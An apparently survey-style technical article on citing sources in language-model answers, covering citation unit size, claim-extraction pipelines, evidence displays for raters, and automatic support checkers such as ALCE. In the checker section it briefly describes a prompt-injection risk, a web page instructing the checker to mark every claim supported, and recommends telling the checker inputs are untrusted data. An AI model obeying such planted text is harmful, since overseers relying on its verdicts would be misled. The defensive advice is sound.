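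OpenAI leaves more of the work to the developer. Its *Citation Formatting* explains how to label the source text, which markers to request and how to extract them from the answer. The developer chooses whether the model cites whole documents, blocks or ranges of lines, and OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems. It also recommends the markers it used in training, because unfamiliar formats lead to more errors.

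OpenAI's suggested prompt tells the model never to invent labels, but the model may not follow that instruction. The sample code for reading citations checks that a label contains only permitted characters, but not that the label exists. If a document had 20 blocks and the model cited "block99", the code would accept it. The code also skips malformed labels without reporting them. The developer therefore has to add code that looks up each label and decide what happens when the lookup fails.

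Another option is to use a mask that prevents the model from writing a nonexistent label. This mask is much simpler than one for quotations because the list of permitted outputs is short and fixed. citeformer's *Guarantees* describes a test in which the prompt demanded citations to sources 7 and 8 when only six existed. The model complied every time without the restriction and never with it. However, a model that must cite something will cite an irrelevant source if it has nothing better, so the permitted labels should include one that means "no suitable source".

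### How large a unit should be

Sentence units prevent cropping within a sentence, but they don't stop the model from choosing the wrong sentences. It could claim that the drug reduces pain, cite S2 and leave out S3. Every check on the pointer would pass. Changing the unit size changes what the model can leave out:

| Unit | Possible evidence for "The drug reduces pain" | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
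| Clause | "An early press release said the drug relieved pain in every patient" | The withdrawal |
| Sentence | S2 | The human trial |
| Two sentences | S1 and S2 | The human trial |
| Whole document | S1 to S4 | Nothing, but the reader has to find the relevant part |

Two-sentence units don't help here because the mouse and human results are in different units. Overlapping units (S1–S2, S2–S3, S3–S4) would let the model cite both results together, though it could still choose S1–S2, which contains only one of them.

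Small units can also lack context that a reader needs. In S3, "it" did not reduce pain, and only the previous sentence identifies "it" as the drug.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested the effect of unit size on four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. The models answered 585 questions about long documents and cited their evidence. They always received the whole document, which the researchers had divided into units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Another model then scored the citations for each statement:

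- **Precision (*P*)** is the share of cited units that contain relevant information.
- **Recall (*R*)** is 1 if the cited units together fully support the statement, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't.
- **F1** combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Citations to larger units cover more text, so the researchers compared only statements with similar numbers of cited sentences. They made 16 comparisons, each for one model and one range of cited sentences. Units of four to eight sentences had the highest F1 in 12 of them, and the smallest available unit never did. For Llama-70B statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, F1 was 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with eight-sentence units.

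Part of this gain probably comes from the scoring. Suppose a statement cites eight consecutive sentences, only one of which is relevant, and that one fully supports it. Scored as eight separate units, the citation has a precision of 1/8 and an F1 of 0.22, but scored as one unit, it has a precision and F1 of 1. Wang and colleagues reply that recall doesn't have this bias, and that it also peaked below the largest unit size in 15 of the 16 comparisons. That is good evidence against very large units, but it doesn't show how much of the gain from citing eight-sentence units instead of single sentences is real.

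The comparison may also be uneven because the statements that cite 8 to 15 sentences may differ in difficulty. When the model cites eight-sentence units, every statement with a single citation falls in this range, including easy ones. When it cites single sentences, a statement falls in this range only if the model cited at least eight, which probably happens more often with difficult statements.

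A second test by Wang and colleagues avoids the problem of uneven groups. They used half the questions to choose a unit size for each of the four question sets, then tested that size on the other half. F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences, although the bias in precision remains. The best size depended on the task. For Llama-70B statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, the best unit was 16 sentences for summaries of government reports, where the evidence tends to form long passages, and four sentences for questions that combine facts from different places. Unit size had little effect on whether the answers were correct.

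Benchmark scores for different unit sizes are therefore not comparable. In one range, Llama-8B scored higher than both Llama-70B and GPT-OSS-120B with two-sentence units but lower than both with four-sentence units.

None of this measures how long people take to check the citations, but Guan measured that in a study of news summaries. Annotators took an average of 31 seconds per claim with a system that cited passages of about 95 tokens, and 9 seconds with another that cited about 22 tokens. They could see only the cited text, so these times don't include looking for missing context. While scoring 200 statements by hand, Wang and colleagues had the impression that they often had to read beyond units of one or two sentences, and that in units of 16 or more sentences, most of the work was finding the relevant part.

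When the model cites a sentence, the system can display the whole paragraph with that sentence marked. Anyone who reads the paragraph around S2 will then also read S3. But in long documents, where a statement and its qualification may be many pages apart, no practical unit size will include both.

### From extracted claims to a summary

A summary of several documents needs more than one pointer per sentence, because the same fact may appear in several sources. Guan's system, CAMS, finds the evidence before it writes the summary:

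1. A language model lists the individual claims in each document and copies a supporting quotation for each.
2. Software searches the document for the quotation and stores its span. If there is no exact match, it accepts a similarity of at least 0.85. It drops claims whose quotations it can't find.
3. Other models group equivalent claims from different documents and flag contradictions. Each group keeps the spans of all its claims.
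4. Software selects the most important and best-supported groups and gives each a label.
5. The language model writes the summary from the selected claims and ends every sentence with one or more labels.
6. Software converts the labels into spans. A support checker tests each sentence, and the system repairs or drops those that fail.

For the invented document, the first step might turn S3 into the claim "The drug did not reduce pain in patients over 60 in the human trial", with S3 as the quotation. The claim is easier to understand on its own because "the drug" has replaced "it", and the span still points to the original wording.

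The first step asks the model to copy quotations, but the reader never has to rely on the copy. In the tests, 88% of the quotations matched exactly, another 9% passed the approximate match, and the system dropped the remaining 3%. If the model drops "not" from a quotation, the approximate match can still find the right span, and the reader will see the "not". However, the model that writes the summary reads the extracted claim instead of the source, so if the claim has the same mistake, the summary can repeat it. Two checks may catch this. The selection step gives a lower score to claims that their own spans don't support, and the support checker in the last step compares the finished sentence with the spans it cites.

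Guan compared CAMS with two other systems on MultiNews, a collection of news articles grouped by event. One was a language model that summarised the articles from a single prompt and cited passages. The other, Attribute First, selects spans from the sources before it writes.

| | Single prompt | Attribute First | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision, scored by a model | 59% | 76% | 84% |
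| Claims that annotators found fully supported | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Time for a person to check a claim | 31 s | 14 s | 9 s |
| Time to produce a summary | 10 s | 28 s | 75 s |

In a separate test on 450 statements with evidence in at least two documents, CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources and Attribute First found 38%. Without the grouping step, CAMS found only 31%. Always citing a second document found 57% of the sources, but with 55% precision, compared with 75% for CAMS.

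On 245 news stories with conflicting reports, the system's summaries gave both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 18% for the single prompt. This helps with one kind of misleading quotation, in which a summary presents a disputed figure as settled. But the selection step can still leave out a qualification that doesn't contradict any source, such as a drug's failure in humans after it worked in mice.

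Every sentence in a CAMS summary leads to at least one real span, however badly the models perform. Guan carefully separates this guarantee from the question of whether the span supports the sentence, and measured what can go wrong along the way:

| Error | Rate |
|---|---|
| The quotation doesn't support the extracted claim | 10%, or 6% after filtering |
| The claim contains a wrongly filled-in name, time or place | 12% |
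| The software finds the wrong occurrence of a repeated quotation | 4% |
| The system merges claims that aren't equivalent | 3% |

When Guan kept the rest of the system but added citations after writing instead of finding the evidence first, precision fell only from 84% to 79%. However, 11% of the sentences in that version had no citation.

CAMS costs about eight times as much per summary as the single prompt. It takes 65 seconds longer to run but saves a person 22 seconds on each claim they check, so it saves time overall if they check at least three claims. That makes it suitable for legal or medical review, but wasteful for summaries nobody will check.

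### Replacing text during generation

In the systems above, the model writes the claim and the software adds evidence beside it. *Guidance*, a 2026 conference paper, presents a method in which software replaces part of the answer itself. The software first collects facts from the documents and splits each one into a beginning and a continuation. During generation, it predicts what the model is about to write. If the prediction matches the beginning of a stored fact, the software inserts that fact and its citation in place of the model's version.

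For example, the invented document could supply the beginning "In the human trial it" and the continuation "did not reduce pain in patients over 60." If the model were about to write "In the human trial it reduced pain", the software would insert the correct sentence instead. String searches and masks can't correct this kind of error, because the false statement is the model's own prose, not a quotation.

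The method needs no additional training. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the LongBench-Cite benchmark, it improved citation F1 by 11.2% over the best existing methods.

The inserted text is verbatim only if the stored facts are. If a model rewrote them while building the collection, the software will insert any mistakes the model made. The software can also select the wrong fact. "The drug reduced pain in" is the beginning of the result for mice, but a model might write the same words when it is about to describe a different trial. The replacement would be accurate and correctly cited but change what the answer was about. A developer who uses this method should mark the inserted sentences, so that readers can tell them from the model's own, and check that the answer still makes sense around them.

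## Showing raters where each claim comes from

Even with a correct pointer, a rater has to find the passage, read it and compare it with the claim. The display affects how long this takes and which parts of the source the rater never reads.

### Building the display

Suppose an AI writes this about the invented document: "The drug reduced pain in mice but not in patients over 60, and 1.5 mg is a safe dose." Building a display for checking it takes six steps:

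1. Divide the answer into claims.
2. Attach at least one span of source text to each claim.
3. Highlight the claim and its span in the same colour.
4. Open the source at the span when the rater selects the claim.
5. Show enough text around the span to make its context clear.
6. Mark every claim for which the software found no span.

| Claim | Span | What the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced pain in mice | S2, characters 21 to 51 | Matching highlights |
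| The drug did not reduce pain in patients over 60 | S3, characters 52 to 114 | Matching highlights |
| The dose was 1.5 mg | S1, characters 0 to 20 | Matching highlights |
| 1.5 mg is a safe dose | None | "No support found" |

Smaller claims need less reading per check, but there are more of them to check. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, used news summaries with hand-marked evidence to estimate how many characters of source text a reader has to read:

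| What the reader checks | Exact spans | Whole source sentences | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 128 | 279 | 4,680 |
| One sentence of the summary | 231 | 485 | 7,227 |

With exact spans, checking one fact takes 45% less reading than checking a whole sentence. (The paper reports 54%, but it uses the figure for whole source sentences.) However, the AI-written sentences in the paper's tests contained 2.6 facts on average, so a rater who checked each fact separately would read roughly 333 characters, compared with 231 for the whole sentence. Splitting sentences into separate facts therefore helps a reader who doubts one detail, but can slow down a rater who has to approve the entire answer.

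Splitting can also hide a mistake. The sentence "The drug failed in older patients because the dose was only 1.5 mg" contains two facts that the invented document supports. If the software highlights both, the sentence looks fully supported, although the document doesn't say why the drug failed. The causal claim expressed by "because" needs its own span.

Each additional span gives raters more text to read. Worledge and colleagues timed people checking citations in 2024. Sentences built from quotations had 1.19 citations on average. Sentences from a system that had GPT-4 write the answer first and then searched for sources had 3.14, and they took far longer to check. Google's Gemini gave only one citation per sentence, but its sentences still took longer to check than any of the versions the researchers built from quotations. So the wording of the claim matters as well as the number of spans.

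Matching highlights save the rater from searching. *Traceable Text* (2024) linked phrases in AI-written summaries of medical records to the corresponding phrases in the records. Readers answered questions about the records significantly faster with these links.

Raters may not open a source if it takes a click. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people opened at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. In its own experiment, people judged an AI fact-checker's verdicts and could click to reveal two passages of evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, reports that 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three never opened any. The tasks differed, so the location of the evidence may not explain the whole gap. Still, the safest choice is to show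 the passage next to the claim without requiring a click.

How much surrounding text to show is harder to decide. In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) report comparing two displays in 2023. One showed the source sentence that best matched a summary sentence, plus the sentences before and after it. The other showed the three best-matching sentences from anywhere in the source. Three analysts judged 30 examples, and the three separate matches seemed to provide better support. The test was very small, but the result makes sense for summaries, which often combine facts from different places. Showing each match inside its paragraph would also keep the neighbouring sentences in view.

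Raters can easily miss unsupported claims if the display doesn't mark them. Worledge and colleagues found that citations fully supported only 15.0% of Gemini's sentences in 2024. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes InkSync, an interface that, unlike most displays, highlights text that appears to contain new information and asks the user to verify it. The drawback is that a false alarm can make a rater search the whole document for evidence that the software missed. The display should also distinguish "no support found" from "not searched".

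The wording of these labels matters. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about confidence labels on chatbot answers. One took "high confidence" to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to. A green tick or the word "verified" could likewise lead raters to skip checking a quotation that has only passed a string search. The label "These words are in the source" is more accurate. The same caution applies to automatic support labels and to the marks that debate judges see on matched quotations.

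### LAQuer: letting the reader choose what to check

Most displays fix the links between claims and spans in advance. LAQuer, short for Localized Attribution Queries, finds the evidence only when a reader asks for it:

1. The reader selects some words in the answer.
2. A language model rewrites the selection as a statement that makes sense on its own.
3. The model copies out the source spans that support the statement.
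4. Software searches for those spans in the source, accepting near-matches. If the search fails, it asks the model again, up to five times. After that it falls back on the answer's original citation or, if there is none, on all the source documents.

Suppose the answer is "The drug reduced pain in mice. It had no effect in patients over 60", and the reader selects the second sentence. On its own, "it" could refer to anything, so the model rewrites the selection as "The drug had no effect on pain in patients over 60." S3 supports this but also refers to the drug as "it", so the system should also return the words "The drug" from S2.

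Hirsch and colleagues tested this on summaries of several news articles and on long answers to questions. The table shows the results for answers without citations. A support checker estimated how often the text shown was enough to support the rewritten statement, and the researchers judged a small sample themselves.

| | Summaries | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Words to read in the full documents | 1,682 | 4,637 |
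| Words to read in LAQuer's spans | 32 | 38 |
| Supported by the full documents, according to the checker | 84.5% | 71.0% |
| Supported by LAQuer's spans, according to the checker | 49.7% | 65.4% |
| Supported by the full documents, according to the researchers | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Supported by LAQuer's spans, according to the researchers | 39.0% | 59.5% |

(The word counts leave out common words such as "the".)

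LAQuer cut the reading by about 98% or more, but the source spans it selected often left out evidence identifying the broader subject. In one example, they covered the "issues" in a confirmation hearing but nothing that identified the Supreme Court. A reader who sees only the spans can't tell whether the evidence is missing from the source or only from the selection, so the display needs a way to expand the spans.

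The researchers also tried matching the selection to the source by the similarity of the model's internal representations. This did much worse. The checker found support for only 13.1% of statements in summaries and 18.0% in long answers.

No readers took part in these tests. GPT-4o split the answers into facts, and software treated the matching words as the reader's selections. Real readers might select vaguer phrases, or only the parts they already doubt. They would also have to wait for new language model calls after each selection. LAQuer seems better suited to someone with a specific doubt than to a rater who has to check everything, because it never prompts the reader to check a claim that looks fine.

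### Putting the most useful sentence first

In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) rank all the candidate sentences so that the rater can read from the top and stop when the evidence is sufficient. A system that shows a fixed set of evidence may show too little for the rater to reach a decision, or so much that it wastes the rater's time.

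An example is the claim that *Telos* was an album by a band formed in New York City. One sentence says that *Telos* is an album by Forevermore, and another says that Forevermore was formed in Indianapolis. Refuting the claim takes both sentences. A third sentence that repeats who made the album would be relevant but redundant.

The best method they tested builds the list one sentence at a time. A language model picks the most informative sentence, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. To score a ranking, let *r* be the number of sentences a rater has to read before having enough evidence, and *r*\* the lowest number possible with a perfect ranking. The score is

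1 / (*r* − *r*\* + 1).

If two sentences would be enough but the rater has to read three, the score is 1/2. Over 1,000 claims, GPT-4o scored 0.75 on average when it picked sentences one at a time and 0.69 when it ranked them all at once. When it picked them one at a time, it averaged 0.94 on claims that needed one sentence, 0.73 on claims that needed two and 0.51 on claims that needed three or more.

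In a user study, five people with a computer-science background checked 100 claims. They used either ranked evidence, which they revealed sentence by sentence, or a fixed set of evidence that a language model had selected.

| | Ranked evidence | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong decisions | 1% | 3% |
| Could not decide | 5% | 23% |
| Sentences read, on average | 2.48 | 3.85 |
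| Read more than necessary | 10% | 35% |

The reduction in reading is encouraging, but the order of the sentences may not explain the better decisions. People with the ranked list could read every candidate sentence, while people with the fixed set could read only the sentences in it. A fairer comparison would have let both groups see all the evidence.

Stopping early is also riskier in practice than in this test. Alt and colleagues chose claims that had enough evidence for a decision, and checked samples to confirm that the evidence was consistent. For the claim "The drug reduces pain", a system might rank S2 first, and a rater who stopped there would miss the failed human trial in S3. One precaution is to run a separate search for the sentence that most strongly contradicts or limits the claim, and always show it alongside the top result.

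### Highlights make wrong answers look right

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of highlighting when the wording stays the same. In Highlighted Chain of Thought, a language model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts. It then writes its reasoning and tags the places where it uses those facts. Software turns the tags into matching colours. The source is the question itself, either an arithmetic problem or a passage with a question about it.

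The researchers chose 120 answers, half of them wrong, and made a copy of each without the highlights. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, with or without highlights, and had up to two minutes per answer.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |
| Accuracy on correct answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |

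Highlights made people faster and more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. People accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the share of correct answers, and *H*₁ and *H*₀ are the rater's accuracy on correct and wrong answers, overall accuracy is

*P* = *aH*₁ + (1 − *a*)*H*₀.

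Given the figures above, highlights raise overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would have raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 17 benchmarks, because the models were usually right. The models did worse on SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations, and there the estimate fell for all five models.

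Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the AI gives 1,000 answers and 900 are correct:

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 815 | 782 |
| Correct answers rejected | 140 | 191 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45 | 28 |

Highlights improve the total, but they also lead raters to accept 17 more wrong answers. Leaving aside the time saved, highlights do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a correct one. This is likely in medicine or law, and perhaps also when the ratings become training data, since the model would then learn from the accepted mistakes.

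Part of the effect may come from how the researchers handled the time limit. When someone ran out of time, the researchers recorded that person's decision as "incorrect", which counted as a success if the answer was wrong and a failure if it was correct. People without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would shift the results in the observed direction. Accuracy also varied widely between people. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

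One of the misjudged answers shows how highlights can mislead. The passage described a football match in which Garrett Hartley kicked field goals of 46, 19 and 37 yards in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted only the first two and answered that there were two, and users accepted the answer. Checking the highlighted facts would not have exposed the error, because both were correct and the third goal was in the unmarked text.

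In another case, the highlights correctly marked the numbers in a problem, but the model then calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights link an answer to its inputs but don't show whether the steps in between are correct.

*VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even specialists in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) could trust wrong AI output too much when it came with helpful-looking diagrams.

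Showing raters passages from the source may be safer than showing them AI-written explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people checked answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants had either the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or an AI-written explanation of the answer. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People with the paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, but people with explanations missed more errors, even though some explanations of wrong answers included arguments that the answer was wrong. There were signs that the full article worked better for complicated answers.

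A display can reduce these risks by keeping unmarked text fully legible. Fading everything else helps a rater find the evidence, but makes an overlooked fact like the third field goal even harder to notice. Raters could also write down a judgement before they see the AI's evidence, but *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that such measures have made people rely less on AI without making them better at knowing when to rely on it.

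### PaperTrail: less trust, but no more editing

PaperTrail also shows what an answer leaves out, which highlights alone can't do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built it for researchers who ask an AI about scientific papers:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model extracts the claims from each paper, and software finds sentences that may support them.
2. After the AI answers a question, a language model splits the answer into claims.
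3. Software and a language model pick out the claims in the papers that are relevant to the question and match them with the claims in the answer.
4. The display lists the relevant claims on cards, each with its evidence. Teal cards are for claims that the answer includes and red cards for those it omits. A bar shows what share the answer covers.

If an answer about the invented document mentioned only the mice, the software would show a red card for the failed human trial. Red cards can therefore expose a selective answer, as long as the software extracts the omitted claim and recognises it as relevant. In separate tests, the extraction step found 88% of the claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts and 62% of the claims in a set generated by another AI, so an answer with no red cards may still be incomplete.

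The researchers compared PaperTrail with an ordinary display, in which clicking a highlighted sentence showed the matching source text. Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA used both displays. Each of their two tasks was to improve a 300-word AI-written draft about papers on Mars exploration, with a suggested time of about 20 minutes. "Reliance" measures how much of the draft's wording they kept, where 1 means they changed nothing.

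| | PaperTrail | Ordinary highlights | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 3.68 | 4.22 | Yes |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.73 | No |
| Confidence in their edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 4.27 | No |
| Usability score | 4.48 | 5.05 | Yes |
| Clicks | 12.5 | 8.3 | No |

People trusted the AI less when they used PaperTrail, but they kept just as much of its text. With ordinary highlights, people who trusted the AI more tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06.

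Lack of time is one likely reason. More than half of participants mentioned it, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail took about 90 seconds on average to answer a new question, though answers to a set of suggested questions were ready in advance. Some participants also found the display cluttered on a laptop screen. The researchers excluded 12 other people who completed the study, some because slow responses had kept them from using the information at all.

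A more basic problem with the reliance score is that it counts changed words whether or not the changes were improvements. Someone who checked every claim and found no errors would score the same as someone who checked nothing. Rewriting a correct sentence would lower the measured reliance, while correcting a single wrong number would barely change it. The study therefore shows that PaperTrail made people more sceptical and that they did not edit more, but not whether they found more errors.

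### What to measure before adopting a display

The most important test is whether raters catch more wrong answers with the display than without it. Trust ratings are a poor substitute. Warren and colleagues tested confidence and source labels on 5,151 people and found that the labels slightly changed how participants perceived a chatbot, but that these effects disappeared once participants learned whether its answer was right.

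An evaluator needs about 120 judgements of wrong answers for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the Highlighted Chain of Thought study. This assumes that the judgements are independent. They aren't if each rater makes several, so the real number is higher. If 5% of the AI's answers are wrong, the evaluator needs 2,400 judgements per display in total. Planting errors in 30% of the answers reduces this to 400.

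Irons and colleagues planted errors by asking a language model for plausible but wrong answers, then editing them to match the correct ones in format and detail. An evaluator of highlights should also plant errors in the links between claims and spans. These examples use the invented document:

| Claim | Highlighted span | Correct response | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug reduces pain in patients | "The drug reduced pain in mice." | Reject | Raters notice the highlight but don't compare it with the claim |
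| The drug relieved pain in every patient | "the drug relieved pain in every patient" | Reject | Raters stop reading at the end of the highlight |
| The drug failed in older patients because the dose was only 1.5 mg | S1 and S3 | Reject | Raters check the facts but not the connection between them |
| 1.5 mg is a safe dose | None | Mark as unsupported | Raters overlook claims without highlights |
| The drug did not reduce pain in patients over 60 | S2 | Accept, and find S3 | Raters don't look beyond a wrong highlight |

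The evaluator should give one group the display and another group the same answers without highlights. A third group with only the full document would show whether the display hides anything important. For each group, the evaluator should record:

- accuracy on correct and wrong answers separately, along with the overall accuracy expected at the AI's real error rate;
- how often raters can't decide or run out of time, without counting these as rejections;
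- the total time per answer, including loading and any reading outside the highlights;
- how often raters open the source and read past the highlighted span;
- if they edit the answer, how many planted errors they correct and how many new ones they introduce.

The raters should work under their usual time pressure over several sessions. In the fact-checking study described at the start, the benefit of quotations faded as raters got more practice, which a single session would not have shown. Practice could also help, since people who regularly find planted errors may learn to read the unmarked text.

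## Testing by machine whether a quotation supports a claim

Raters can't check every claim in a large training set or a busy product. Developers therefore often leave the judgement to a support checker. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims and drop sentences with nothing to check, such as "I'm happy to help".
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Pair each claim with the quotations that the answer gives for it.
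4. Have a model label the pair.

The early steps can change the verdict too. In the clinical-guideline test, Zhang and colleagues counted a quotation only towards the claim sentence just before it. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its quotations at the end of the answer, so its earlier claims were counted as having none. Rewriting can also add mistakes, such as replacing "it" with the wrong name.

Zhang and colleagues used four labels. In these examples, S1 to S4 again stand for the four sentences of the invented document:

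| Claim | Quotation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced pain in mice | S2 | Fully supported |
| At a dose of 1.5 mg, the drug reduced pain in mice | S2 | Partly supported |
| The drug is safe for mice | S2 | Unsupported |
| The drug reduced pain in trial patients over 60 | S2 and S3 | Contradicted |

A system's score depends heavily on whether partial support counts. Counting it would raise Claude Opus 5's score from 37.1% to 97.7%. *InsightRAG* (2026), which presents a system that writes scientific surveys, includes full and partial support in its "Supported" rate. Comparing published rates therefore requires first checking whether each one includes partial support.

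In 347 of the 401 cases where a quotation did not fully support Claude Opus 5's claim, the claim added something missing from the quotation. For example, the model wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quotation recommended the aspirin without saying when to start. In the other cases, the claim made a recommendation stronger than the source did (40), applied it to a wider group (9) or turned an association into a cause (5). When Zhang and colleagues told the models that quotations must support every point of a claim, support improved for most models.

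Some checkers need other labels. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* has a label for passages that contradict each other when nothing shows which is right. The claim that the drug relieved pain in every patient would get this label if the invented document did not mention that the company withdrew its statement. For legal work, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) separates direct support from support that depends on an inference, such as one from a definition or an exception elsewhere in the law.

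### From "attributable to identified sources" to ALCE

Many of these checkers are based on a standard from Google, which *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) named "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). Let *P* be the passages that a system gives as evidence for a sentence *s*. The sentence meets the standard if a typical listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*" is true.

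The sentence has to make sense by itself before anyone can apply this test, and replacing the pronouns may not be enough. For example, "George Harrison was 25 years old" has no pronouns but is incomplete without a date. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" fixes this. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports the full sentence, although the reader has to do the subtraction.

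Rashkin and colleagues had raters apply the standard in two stages. The raters first read the answer without the source and said whether they understood all of it. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported the answer. Hiding the source at first made them stricter, because a source can supply a meaning that the answer fails to express. They also had to reject any answer that left out important context or changed even a small detail.

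Two years later, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the raters with an entailment model. Its benchmark, ALCE, became a common way to score citations. ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as one statement and tests it as written, so the model may receive "It did not reduce pain" with nothing to show what "it" refers to. The model also gets no instructions about missing context.

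ALCE computes two scores. Let *C* be the set of passages that a statement *s* cites, and let φ(*evidence*, *s*) be 1 if the model classifies the evidence as entailing *s* and 0 otherwise.

- **Citation recall** is 1 for a statement if it has at least one citation and φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. The score for an answer is the average over its statements.
- A citation *c* is **irrelevant** if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, it can't support the statement alone, and the other citations support it just as well without *c*.
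- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0. The score for an answer is the average over its citations.

Take the claim "The drug reduced pain in mice but not in trial patients over 60", with citations to S1, S2 and S3. Together the three sentences entail it, so recall is 1. The precision of each citation depends on two tests:

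| Citation | Does it entail the claim alone? | Do the other two entail the claim? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (the dose) | No | Yes | 0 |
| S2 (mice) | No | No | 1 |
| S3 (human trial) | No | No | 1 |

S1 is irrelevant, and precision is 2/3.

If two passages each entail the claim alone, both count as precise under these rules, even though one would be enough. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because people often cite several sources for an important point.

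However, under these rules, adding a useful citation can lower precision. Suppose the answer also cites an abstract that states the whole claim in one sentence. S2 and S3 now fail both tests, because neither supports the whole claim alone and the abstract makes each unnecessary, so precision falls from 2/3 to 1/4. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. *ALiiCE* (2024) avoids it by first splitting the sentence into smaller claims. S2 then entails the claim about mice by itself and counts as precise.

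If the claim ended with a single unsupported detail, such as "and it is cheap", recall would fall to 0, and so would the precision of every citation, including S2 and S3.

Scoring code can get this last rule wrong. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reports that an earlier version of the paper's software credited a citation that supported a statement on its own, even when all the citations together failed. Correcting this lowered precision on one question set from 0.56 to 0.51. Adding evidence never destroys an entailment in strict logic, but it can change a checker's result. Mody's checker reads at most 512 tokens, so it can miss a passage near the end of a long input. Extra text can also cancel a statement, as the second half of S4 does.

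A system can easily get high citation scores by copying its sources. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer, citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, compared with 73.6% and 72.5% for ChatGPT at the time. But the copied sentences contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, while ChatGPT's answers contained 40.4%. A system that quotes its sources therefore needs a separate test of whether it answers the question.

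### Trained entailment models and prompted general models

ALCE's checker, TRUE, is an 11-billion-parameter model trained on six collections of labelled text pairs. It takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis. Mody's main checker is a smaller model that outputs a probability, and the software accepts any value of 0.5 or higher.

Models like these need little compute to check thousands of claims, and their verdicts are repeatable. But a yes-or-no model can't mark a claim as partly supported, and a developer can't give it instructions on what counts as support. Whether it accepts "about 60%" as a match for 58.7%, for example, depends on its training data.

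A general language model can follow written rules. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tells the model to respect the precision that words like "about" imply, and not to treat rounding or a change of units as a contradiction. *InsightRAG*'s prompt forbids outside knowledge and any inference from a paper's title. The ban on outside knowledge is especially important for general models, because they may accept a true claim that the quotation doesn't support.

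In 2023, Gao and colleagues tried to detect partial support with ChatGPT, a general model, and got poor results. But the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes proposals to replace entailment models with general ones, and the four-label checker used by Zhang and colleagues is a general model with a prompt.

Three precautions are worth copying from recent systems:

- Sample the verdict several times. Zhang and colleagues took the majority of three, with extra rounds to break ties.
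- Tell the model that the claim and the passages are untrusted data, as *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* does. Otherwise a web page could include an instruction to mark every claim as supported.
- Ask for the passage that decided the verdict, then search the source for it. The checker is a language model too and can misquote.

For a high-volume system, a sensible compromise is to check every pair of quotation and claim with a model trained for this task, and send only the doubtful pairs to a general model. How well this works depends on both models' error rates, which the developer has to measure.

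### Quotation, paragraph or whole document

The checker can read the quotation alone, the paragraph around it or the entire source, and the verdict may differ each time. In this table, the sentences on either side of the quotation stand in for its paragraph:

| Claim | Quotation | Quotation alone | With neighbouring sentences | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug did not reduce pain in patients over 60 | S3 | Partly supported, since "it" could be anything | Fully supported | Fully supported |
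| The dose was 1.5 mg, and the drug did not reduce pain in patients over 60 | S3 | Partly supported | Partly supported | Fully supported |
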